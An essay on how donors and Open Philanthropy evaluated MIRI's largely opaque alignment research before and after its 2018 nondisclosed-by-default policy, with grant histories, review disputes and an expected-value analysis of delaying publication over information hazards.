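# Judging alignment research that is nondisclosed by default

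## How outsiders judged MIRI's research before 2018

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was among the first organizations to work on it. MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that became its largest institutional funder, the institute spent several years mainly explaining the problem to others through essays, conversations with intellectuals and a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. MIRI depended on donations, and many of its donors could not follow its mathematics.

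Most of that research was called agent foundations, mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that foundational research now will make aligned systems easier to develop later. The reasoning is roughly that somebody who builds a very capable AI system without a good account of how it should reason is guessing, and a wrong guess early in the design may be extremely hard to correct at the end. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared such guesses to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. The choice looked trivial, but it still causes security holes decades later.

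MIRI calls what this kind of research produces deconfusion, meaning clearer concepts that let people think about a subject without talking nonsense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave an example in an email that Soares (2016) printed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. People joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous. It takes some work to turn that joke into the problem of how to build a system that has no preference about whether anyone presses the switch. The first proposed solution failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress because a student who has seen it fail will not make the same mistake.

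Logical induction, which the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues worked out in 2016, is the example that matters most for MIRI's later history. It is a general method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and for revising those probabilities as proofs arrive. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the example of the digit of pi that stands 10<sup>100</sup> places after the decimal point, which nobody knows. In ordinary probability theory, the probability that this digit is a 7 must be either zero or one, and only the calculation will show which, but a sensible person would say one in ten. The method works like a stock market in which each share pays a dollar if a certain statement turns out to be true. The price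 of the share is the statement's probability, and the prices are reasonable if no trader has a strategy that beats the market forever. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it gives a definite meaning to "reasoning well about things you haven't proved yet". MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) describes it as possibly the institute's most significant technical result to date.

### The evidence a donor had

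While MIRI published its research, a donor could start checking on it by looking at its papers. Between January 2015 and March 2016 it released ten that bore directly on its research agendas, and in 2016 two papers with MIRI authors appeared at UAI, a leading AI conference. Counting papers took no expertise, but a low count was weak evidence against MIRI because it had deliberately chosen problems that fit badly into academic journals. A donor who wanted more than a count had to find an expert.

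MIRI worked outside academia, and its problems often belonged to no established subfield. Open Philanthropy thought that relatively few people clearly had the background to judge the work. Donors relied on a small circle of people who had talked with the staff at length. When donations increased at the end of 2016, MIRI thought that some might have been prompted by public recommendations from an investment analyst, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two Open Philanthropy employees.

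MIRI's accounts were much easier to judge than its research. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and took in slightly less. In 2016 it raised $2,285,200 from 571 donors, enough that California law now required an independent audit. Soares also told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and the staff to run the organization. Figures like these let a donor see that MIRI spent roughly what it said it would, but not whether its researchers found anything.

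Unusually for a research group, MIRI also forecast its own progress each year and later scored the actual result. Soares made the predictions at first, and Garrabrant took over for 2018. The scale ran from 1 ("limited" progress) through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists all the forecasts and scores. In the table below, the forecast comes before the arrow and the score after it.

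| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (forecast only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (reasoning about unproved statements, and about a world that contains the reasoner) | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself) | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance (systems that stay safe despite their designers' mistakes) | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
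| Value specification (getting human goals into a system) | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |

Eight of the fifteen forecasts for 2015 to 2017 were exactly right, but a donor can learn more from the misses. In 2016 MIRI had planned to set Vingean reflection aside after several years without a major advance, but logical induction then solved a number of outstanding problems in that area. On error tolerance, MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reported less progress than expected. MIRI planned to give the subject more attention, but progress fell short by the same margin the next year. MIRI was doing better than it expected at pure theory and worse at some of the problems closer to machine learning.

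These numbers are open to doubt because the people who made the forecasts also scored them, and "modest" has no fixed meaning. But a charity gains little from publicly giving itself a 1, and as long as the papers were published, a skeptic could look up the result behind a 5 and judge whether it deserved the score. MIRI also acknowledged that regrouping its research areas made its forecasts look more accurate. In March 2018 it merged most of the last three areas in the table into a single category, "robust delegation", for which the 2016 forecast was a 3 and the score a 4. MIRI pointed out that this near miss combined several errors in opposite directions.

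The ratings in the same post include research that MIRI had not yet written up, but not research that it did not expect to make public in the near future. So by early 2018, the public ratings were no longer meant to cover all of MIRI's work. The 2018 forecast is the latest one known, and it is unclear whether MIRI ever scored it or made another.

Soares had also set a longer-range test. In 2015 he gave MIRI the goal of a "naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical model of a perfect agent that has unlimited computing power and exists outside the world it reasons about. A naturalized version would have to be part of that world. He called the goal very ambitious and wrote that if MIRI made no concrete progress towards it over the following four years, he would lose confidence in the approach and eventually change course dramatically. That is a better commitment than most donors get from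 a research group, but it depends on somebody being able to recognize concrete progress.

### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

Open Philanthropy then set up a review that no ordinary donor could have run, because it was considering a large grant and found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate. MIRI sent it five papers or results from the previous eighteen months. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards work by newer staff, since it wanted to know what one more hire would add. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was one of the funder's advisers.

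Four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's program on risks from advanced AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and what it had to do with safety. The staff and the advisers then met for a full day to compare impressions.

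The fifth item was logical induction. MIRI had not written it up yet and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation in person and wrote their own assessments.

Reviewers of the written papers had to estimate how hard it would be for somebody else to get the same results, a useful question because a specialist can answer it without taking any view on AI risk. The answers in Open Philanthropy's collection varied widely. The paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar deals with proof-checking software that can reason about proofs made in its own logic, and its outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about making predictions when the right answers may take arbitrarily long to arrive.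 One reviewer thought that any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly, and found gaps in the proof, after which MIRI published clarifications. A donor could reasonably be unsure when two specialists differed this much over a finished paper on a fairly standard topic.

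The advisers were even less enthusiastic about the work's relevance to AI safety. One called the Fallenstein and Kumar paper the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of, but felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research because he or she thought real AI systems would reason mostly by rough heuristics, not by proving theorems. An adviser complained that a third paper, *Inductive Coherence*, describes what a reasoner will eventually do given unlimited time, when one wants to know whether a system that thinks for a while and then acts is behaving reasonably. This adviser added that he or she might well have misunderstood the result.

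Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It considered Fallenstein and Kumar's work a notable exception and reported mixed opinions on one unfinished draft. It compared the total output to what might be expected of an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. There was a strong consensus among the advisers that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data.

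Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It decided that any figure from nothing up to that amount was defensible, and settled on $500,000 for one year. The technical verdict kept the grant from being larger, but Open Philanthropy had several other reasons to make one. It did not fully trust its own assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic of the advisers. It gave MIRI credit for having described the alignment problem early and in depth, when hardly anyone else was doing so. It hoped that a newer research agenda, closer to machine learning, might turn out better. It also thought MIRI deserved payment for the time its senior staff had put into the review.

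The funder chose the sum partly to "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", which is unusual for a grant, and it knew that other donors would be reading. It said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year. To continue support beyond two years, it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, good results from the machine learning agenda, or some new kind of benefit.

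The grant was still very good news for MIRI financially. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest in its history. Other donors seem to have hesitated. The institute's autumn fundraiser brought in $595,947 against a target of $750,000. At least one skeptic suspected that the funder's lukewarm write-up was the reason, though donors might equally have been waiting to see what others gave. But December was unusually strong, and MIRI finished the year 44% above 2015, with a good deal of the increase coming from the grant itself.

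### Was the verdict too harsh?

Some people who knew MIRI's work thought it was unfair to compare it to a graduate student's. One donor, who had spent about three years talking with MIRI's researchers, called the comparison bemusingly unfair. He thought much of the value lay in finding a precise way to state a problem, after which the solution may not be technically hard. A reviewer who asks how difficult the theorems were will miss that value. He also knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics and thought MIRI's output might match that of the most talented of them, a much higher standard than the comparison implied.

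One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers replied to the donor that the reviews had looked closely at how MIRI framed its problems and had found the framing inadequate. *Inductive Coherence* proposes a standard that good probabilities for mathematical statements should meet. An outside reviewer had asked at length why this standard was the right one and found no answer in the paper. The donor granted that he had mischaracterized the review. That left a smaller disagreement about how to judge a group that cannot clearly explain the value of its work. The donor was inclined to give such a group the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy was inclined to suspect that the work had less substance.

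MIRI's own defense conceded much of the criticism. One reviewer had estimated that the work in one paper would take a graduate student a day or two. Soares wrote that this review was quite good and that he agreed with "pretty much all of it". He thought neither that paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was compelling alone, but MIRI was interested in how they fitted together. One paper shows how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than one. The other shows how to respect observed patterns, so that a distant digit of pi is considered as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The obvious methods for doing these two things turned out to clash, and noticing the clash and then finding a way around it led to logical induction. MIRI had thought of the two papers as a single result, but the funder reviewed them separately.

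Soares had also told the funder beforehand how he expected outside reviewers to judge the papers. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a good review, a 60% chance of an indifferent one and a 20% chance of a bad one. He gave the paper on delayed feedback only an 8% chance of a good review. Both forecasts were sound. His forecast for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was much worse. He gave it a 10% chance of a good review, and the reviewer praised it highly.

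Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's advance warning that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, unless they had much more back-and-forth with MIRI than they had time for. If that is right, a poor review is almost no evidence for or against such progress. Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares published. He thought that complicated proofs mostly show where MIRI is still flailing, and that the techniques that will one day matter will have simple cores, which make a reviewer think "Oh I could have thought of that." He may well have been right about how ideas mature, but his remark doesn't help a donor much, because a simple idea that anyone could have had looks the same whether it is deep or trivial.

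A more skeptical commentator pointed out that the review had used outside specialists, 100 hours of Dewey's time, and two people who had worked with MIRI before. If such people were unconvinced, he argued, the most likely explanation was that the research was not very good, and blaming a failure of understanding made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group. Soares conceded part of this. He said he had been surprised by how far apart he and Dewey were, and that he had explained himself badly by trying to name the specific disaster that each piece of mathematics would prevent, when MIRI did not choose its problems that way. The commentator bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review of MIRI would be no more favorable than this one.

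### Dewey's ten percent

Open Philanthropy had withheld the details of its reasoning. In 2017 Dewey explained his own and attached numbers to it, which makes his assessment the clearest statement of the case against agent foundations from this period. He was also sympathetic to MIRI, and agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfying, that an advanced system might reach a point after which nobody can intervene, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic.

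Dewey had two doubts about MIRI's research. The first was whether its approach suited the problem. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning, built up from principles, but Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system, even though AIXI, the most developed example, had been around for years. The second was that so few AI researchers had taken up the work. Even thoughtful researchers who cared about alignment and had taken up other topics MIRI proposed had not pursued this one. Because of these doubts, he put the probability that the research would significantly help people build aligned systems in time at about 20%, assuming that it reached a high level of maturity and that little other alignment work took place.

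Dewey then considered alternatives to MIRI's research. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach that suited existing machine learning and, if it worked, would leave little for MIRI's theory to add. This halved his estimate to around 10%, which he regarded as the figure to act on.

The second doubt is the shakiest, as Dewey recognized. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a real step forward in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had embraced it, and he blamed poor communication and the habits of academia for that. The same causes could also explain the AI researchers' reaction. Dewey answered that a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory work seriously rated it highly, whereas he had no comparable advocates for the rest of agent foundations. He wasn't sure how many it would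 take to change his mind.

Dewey's ten percent estimate still left a case for funding the research. Very few people worked on these problems, so a funder's support would make a large difference if the research did matter. He was glad to see some of it funded and thought MIRI's existing size was about right, but he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

### One favorable review

In October 2017, going by the date on its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million to MIRI over three years. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, close to the level Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016, and was intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy made further grants in 2019 and 2020. The skeptical commentator lost his bet, and the winner had him send the $1,000 to MIRI.

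The main change was that Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of the logical induction paper from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding both by at least one of its close advisers and by the field at large. It had never before found anyone who met all of those conditions and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. Less importantly, it had by now made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

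On balance, the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of MIRI's research. One favorable review nevertheless mattered a great deal because Open Philanthropy practices what it calls hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few may succeed enormously. It therefore needed to know only whether MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", not whether it was probably valuable. The most worrying evidence against even a small chance had been that no first-rate outsider seemed to find the mathematics valuable. One who did was enough to remove a good part of that worry, even if many others were unimpressed. Open Philanthropy said it would not normally give a laboratory this much on the strength of one review, but it already had other reasons to think well of MIRI.

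I think most grantmakers would agree that this argument is sound only if the reviewer was as good as the funder believed. Nobody else could check whether that was true.

Open Philanthropy's write-up of its 2016 grant ran to many pages, with anonymized reviews attached, but it explained a later grant more than seven times as large in a few paragraphs. When a critic asked for more, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The critic objected that a panel would have been more reliable than one expert, and that no journal had yet published the paper. Smaller donors could learn that a distinguished reviewer thought highly of the work, but had to take the rest on trust.

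Before 2018, outsiders could at least read MIRI's papers, though MIRI was becoming less keen on writing them. Its review of 2016 reported that Soares considered the time spent on write-ups one of the year's main errors, and MIRI planned to do less of it in 2017. Yet when Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI in 2016, logical induction had been presented for the evaluation in a confidential talk to two people. MIRI called it its most impressive recent result, but Open Philanthropy replied that it would remain substantially uncertain until somebody wrote the work up and it could review it more thoroughly. A year later there was a paper that someone unfamiliar with MIRI's methods could judge, and the grant rose from $500,000 to $3.75 million.

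## The 2018 policy and the argument from dangerous findings

On November 22, 2018, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. The announcement, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), is credited to Soares, though several colleagues helped write it. He called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and MIRI would usually release them only if it expected a specific safety benefit.

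Most computer scientists post their papers publicly online, often before a reviewer has seen them. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), reported that AI researchers were quietly discussing what to do about work that somebody might misuse, and called MIRI's decision to keep its research private by default the most extreme reaction so far. The policy reversed the usual practice of releasing findings unless there was a reason to hold them back. MIRI's researchers needed a reason to release a finding, so any finding that nobody discussed stayed secret.

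### What the rule covered

MIRI announced the rule in 2018 along with the 2017 program, a set of research directions it had already begun, but the rule applied to its other research too. In its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI confirmed that most of its work outside the 2017 program was also nondisclosed by default, and warned readers not to take the public part as typical of the whole.

Soares did not name a person or committee to decide on releases. The clearest description of the procedure is a comment, apparently by him, under Evan Hubinger's *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019). The commenter wrote that a project should be made public, without any bureaucracy, if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. The nondisclosure default was meant for people who felt uneasy about a finding and did not want to decide under pressure. The commenter also expected many researchers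 to decide too quickly that their work was safe, because machine learning rewards publishing. So the researchers had the main say, and he mentioned no role for anyone outside MIRI. Conjecture, an alignment company that later chose a similar default, planned to ask outside alignment researchers whether it should publish each piece of work.

A fair amount of the research stayed public. Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski had just published *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In 2020 Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without deciding beforehand where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Demski posted essays on probability and decision theory. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, worked with Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among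 one's hypotheses.

When Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, they made an exception and agreed that his research would be public by default, though he would still check it for possible harm. He was the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about the danger that training will produce a system with its own goal, different from the one its makers intended. MIRI wrote in its *2019 Fundraiser* (2019) that it was extremely happy with the discussion and research the paper had prompted in other groups. An institute gives up this sort of benefit when it keeps a paper private.

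MIRI published the research closest to existing AI, which warned about methods that everybody already uses and did not give anyone a new one. It withheld the research with no practical use in sight because it was worried about new foundations.

### What MIRI revealed about the 2017 program

The 2017 program grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years before the announcement. The program's aim was to avoid gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values. Gradient descent measures how wrong the network's answers are, shifts every value slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until the answers are good. Nobody chooses what the network does internally to produce those answers. Soares compared the danger of this to evolution, which selected for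 the spread of genes and produced people who like ice cream and use birth control.

Soares wrote that MIRI was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". He meant a method for finding good solutions to as wide a range of problems as gradient descent can, but one that people could understand and direct. It did not have to be fast or convenient, and he said it would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI also wanted to work out parts of cognition in a form that an observer could recognize as thinking, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. It was also experimenting with alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had so far turned into software.

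Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language in which the computer checks that the parts of a program fit together before it runs. The new work suited good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare type of mathematician. This was one reason MIRI now thought that hiring more people would speed up its progress. Recruits could expect clear feedback, such as "did my code type-check?" Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer, was among those who joined.

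Soares said that MIRI would not distribute the technical details any time soon. But he mentioned one result, a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how a reasoning system can justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

A reader could therefore find out what MIRI hoped to build, but not how it planned to build it. Soares knew that many ways of attempting such a thing are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" but believed that MIRI's had a chance, and outsiders could not check whether he was right. The most useful thing he told them was that anyone unexcited by logical induction or by MIRI's decision theory would probably not be excited by the new work either. Open Philanthropy's advisers could use that to help judge the new work.

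### Secrecy before 2018

MIRI had held work back before. An outsider who reviewed alignment charities every year knew of a case from 2010 in which MIRI had decided not to publish something for similar reasons, and believed the work was still secret in 2018. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted in the announcement, said that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which she considered an even more extreme example.

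Supporters of MIRI have said that it spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose logical induction. The dates only partly support this. Garrabrant had the key idea on his way to work in February 2016, and he and Jessica Taylor proved the central result the same day. MIRI announced the paper on September 12, about seven months later. The team spent roughly six of those months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time it was also unsure whether to make the work public. The paper had to be written anyway, so nobody can say how much of the delay was due to caution, and it may have been very little.

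### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares gave several reasons for the new rule. Some were about speed, since researchers may get further if they don't have to explain their ideas or censor their own thoughts. The others were about information hazards, which are risks that arise when true information spreads. In 2025 a MIRI employee answering questions about that year's fundraiser gave only the second kind of reason, saying that the institute had closed its research for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. (The employee added that this fear did not explain why MIRI published no complete list of its outputs and budget.) Of the 2018 reasons, only information hazards could justify keeping a finished result secret, because a group that only wants to save time can publish when it is done.

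The argument starts from the assumption that MIRI succeeds. MIRI expected most of its good to come from the possibility that its research would one day produce a principled understanding of how to direct powerful AI, clear enough to pass on to the people who build it. Such an understanding might also have other uses, and Soares gave an analogy for each of two possibilities.

One was interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the errors can build up. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity instead of a single rounded figure. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The user gets a guaranteed limit on the error, but the calculation gets no faster. Nobody can use this to build a more powerful AI. If MIRI's findings turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should distribute them as widely as it could and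 hope that AI developers would adopt them.

The other was probability theory. It was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory cannot recognize a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. Similarly, a successful theory of alignment might lead to new ideas in capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful rather than safer. Soares thought it much less clear that MIRI would do good by spreading such findings.

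It is hard to tell in advance which kind a finding belongs to. MIRI was producing concepts rather than finished tools, and their future users had not yet thought of how to use them. If somebody worked out exactly what it means for a system to optimize for a goal, that would help people control such systems, but it would also help people build stronger ones. Soares wrote that it is very hard to know which ideas may follow five or ten years after an insight, and that many insights near alignment were "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

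MIRI has a reason to delay publication, because it can release a secret later but cannot take back what it has published. While it waits, it can see where an idea leads, decide which ideas to develop further, and perhaps share a finding with a few careful groups before the general public. Soares thought the delays might be very long. He also acknowledged that each year of waiting leaves other people less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it.

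He meant only to describe how he saw the decision, not to give an argument that should convince any rational person. Still, the reasoning about delay is specific enough to test with numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose MIRI has a finding that is 90% likely to be harmless, like interval arithmetic, and 10% likely to be dangerous, like probability theory. Publishing it immediately does 10 points of good if it is harmless and 50 points of damage if it is dangerous, after subtracting its usefulness for safety. MIRI can also wait until it knows which kind it has and publish only if the finding is harmless, but some of the benefit will be gone by then. These figures are invented.

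| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −50 | 4.0 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short wait, which costs 30% of the benefit | 7 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Long wait, which costs 60% of the benefit | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |

The short wait is the best choice and the long wait is slightly worse than publishing at once. In general, let *q* be the probability that the finding is dangerous, *H* the harm from publishing a dangerous one, *B* the benefit from publishing a harmless one, and *L* the share of that benefit that the wait destroys. Waiting beats immediate publication when

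*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *L* × *B*

The left side is the harm MIRI can expect to avoid by waiting, and the right side is the benefit it can expect to lose. With the figures above, waiting is better if it loses less than about 56% of the benefit. If 30% would be lost, waiting is better when the chance of danger is above roughly 6%.

So a small chance of serious harm can justify a delay even when nearly every finding is harmless, which is the best thing about MIRI's argument. But the table assumes that by the end of the wait MIRI knows whether the finding is dangerous. If MIRI would recognize a dangerous finding only half the time, it would publish the other half after the short wait, and the expected value would fall from 6.3 to 3.8, slightly less than for publishing now. If MIRI learns nothing, the value is 1.3. The short wait is worthwhile only if MIRI catches at least 54% of the dangerous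 findings. Soares's reason for caution was that it is very hard to see where a concept will lead, but the harder that is, the less MIRI can learn from waiting.

Larger stakes make this problem worse. Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI would say that 50 points is far too low for the harm. If the harm is 500 points, publishing now has an expected value of −41, but the short wait is better than permanent silence only if MIRI catches more than 87% of the dangerous findings. An institute that fears an enormous harm and is only moderately good at recognizing it will keep extending the delay, which amounts to deciding never to publish.

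Someone therefore has to examine the findings while they are withheld. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (c. 2023), a set of recommendations to AI labs, proposes review boards with members from safety and security teams, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each publication, and private repositories that record the date of each finding. Soares described nothing comparable at MIRI, where the researchers' own judgment was the main test.

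### Nuclear physics and software bugs

The standard term for the kind of danger MIRI feared, "information hazard", comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists many ways true information can do harm, and two of them fit MIRI's case. An idea hazard exists when a general idea is dangerous even without details, because a competent person can work those out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A development hazard arises when progress in some field gives people new powers that turn out badly, even if nobody is trying to hurt an enemy.

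Bostrom's main historical case is close to what MIRI had in mind. The physicists who developed quantum and particle physics mostly wanted knowledge, but their work laid the theoretical foundations for the atomic bomb. He thinks their failure to worry was perhaps excusable then but would be much less so now that everyone knows the precedent. He also notes that the physicist Leo Szilard had seen the danger by 1933, which suggests that specialists can sometimes recognize a dangerous line of research early. Delay makes the most sense if they can.

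But quantum physics also led to the transistor and the laser, which secrecy might have delayed or prevented. Hardly anyone would say that the physicists of the 1920s should have kept their work to themselves, and Bostrom does not claim that they should have. He catalogs the possible harms of information but leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with its benefits, and he says one would have to answer those questions before reaching a considered view on policy. His paper shows that information can cause the kind of harm MIRI feared, but it gives no reason to think that MIRI's findings were likely to do so.

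Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people who notice that someone is hiding it may conclude that it is valuable. MIRI had said publicly that it was looking for a replacement for gradient descent and that the results might be too dangerous to publish. Few people at the leading AI companies seem likely to have acted on that hint, but only because most of them did not expect MIRI to find a replacement.

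In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a publication gives more help to people who would misuse a technology or to those who would guard against it. AI researchers who argue for openness often borrow their reasons from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. This tends to work well because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches many users automatically.

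Some flaws are harder to fix than software bugs. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often more like the locks than like software. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. MIRI's newsletter quoted their comparison with software at some length.

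The paper supports MIRI less than the newsletter might suggest. Shevlane and Dafoe write mainly about deliberate misuse, whereas MIRI was afraid that well-meaning companies would build something they could not control. An appendix does extend the method to accidents, replacing attackers with people who are careless or who put other goals ahead of safety. The main defense in that case is to fix the technology itself. For instance, the developers of a program that writes offensive text could hold it back until they had solved the problem. MIRI's plan was similar, except that MIRI would have been waiting for a solution to the whole alignment problem.

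Shevlane and Dafoe also observe that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even very capable groups are in that zone. If MIRI's findings were as deep as it hoped, they would be discoveries of this kind, and the leading AI companies would gain most from their publication. But a company has to understand a finding before it can use it, and Soares complained in the announcement that even people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what they were for. Publication can do less harm when the work is harder to follow, at least until somebody explains it better.

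Their advice on early research is more favorable to MIRI. They say a paper should be judged by the whole family of methods that may grow out of it, not by its present weaknesses. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some people objected that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Later models soon became easier to steer.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the benefits of openness that are unrelated to security, such as "better monitoring of scientific investments". They say their framework should be only one input to a decision on what to publish. For an institute that depends on donations, the benefits they leave out matter a great deal.

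### Would somebody else find it anyway?

Secrecy achieves little if another group will soon make the same discovery. GPT-2 is limited evidence for this objection. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model while OpenAI was still withholding it, but OpenAI had already published the method. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many people may be able to rebuild a system from a paper even when very few could have had the paper's original insight. MIRI was withholding the insights, which are harder to reproduce.

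They also reject outright one form of the objection, that some other group will publish the result anyway. In their view, a researcher who says this should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to make, because otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. That is reasonable advice for a field that might agree on a common rule, but in 2018 MIRI was almost alone in withholding its results, and doing so could not stop anyone else from publishing.

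Rediscovery changes the order of the choices in the worked example only if other people are likelier to find the dangerous ideas than the harmless ones. If they would find both at the same rate, the good and the harm from publication shrink by the same proportion. But they are probably likelier to find the dangerous ones, because companies pay thousands of people to look for ways to make AI more powerful, and far fewer to look for concepts that only make it easier to understand. If there is a 46% chance that others would soon publish the dangerous finding anyway, and no such chance for the harmless one, publishing now is as good as the short wait. If the chance is higher, publishing now is better. MIRI's secrecy was therefore least likely to contain the ideas it had most reason to hide.

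### How dangerous were the findings?

Researchers may also overrate their own insights. People who have spent years on a problem are likely to think their ideas about it are powerful, and an idea that might be dangerous sounds more important than one that is unfinished. Soares partly conceded this when he wrote that MIRI had sometimes concluded, on reflection, that its fears were "paranoid or silly". He thought the rule helped even in those cases, because researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers later.

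The few cases that outsiders know about suggest that such fears were usually too strong, but these cases are a biased sample, because MIRI would have kept any truly dangerous finding secret. MIRI checked logical induction carefully before releasing it, and two years later Soares wrote that it had no practical use for machine learning researchers and was not meant to have one. Timeless decision theory is even further from engineering.

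Reviews from before 2018 offer a better reason for doubt. Dewey and Open Philanthropy's advisers were skeptical that agent foundations would help with real AI systems, and a theory that engineers can't use to make a system safer probably can't help them make it stronger either. MIRI's critics therefore had little reason to fear publication, and much less than its admirers had. Soares came close to taking both positions in one post. He compared most of MIRI's current research to Faraday's laboratory journals, which were of little use to most scientists until Maxwell condensed them into a few equations, but he also wanted to protect the world from what the research might become. These views are compatible if the danger lies many years ahead. In that case, though, the early notes posed little danger, and MIRI could have shown more of them at the start.

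### If AGI comes soon from deep learning

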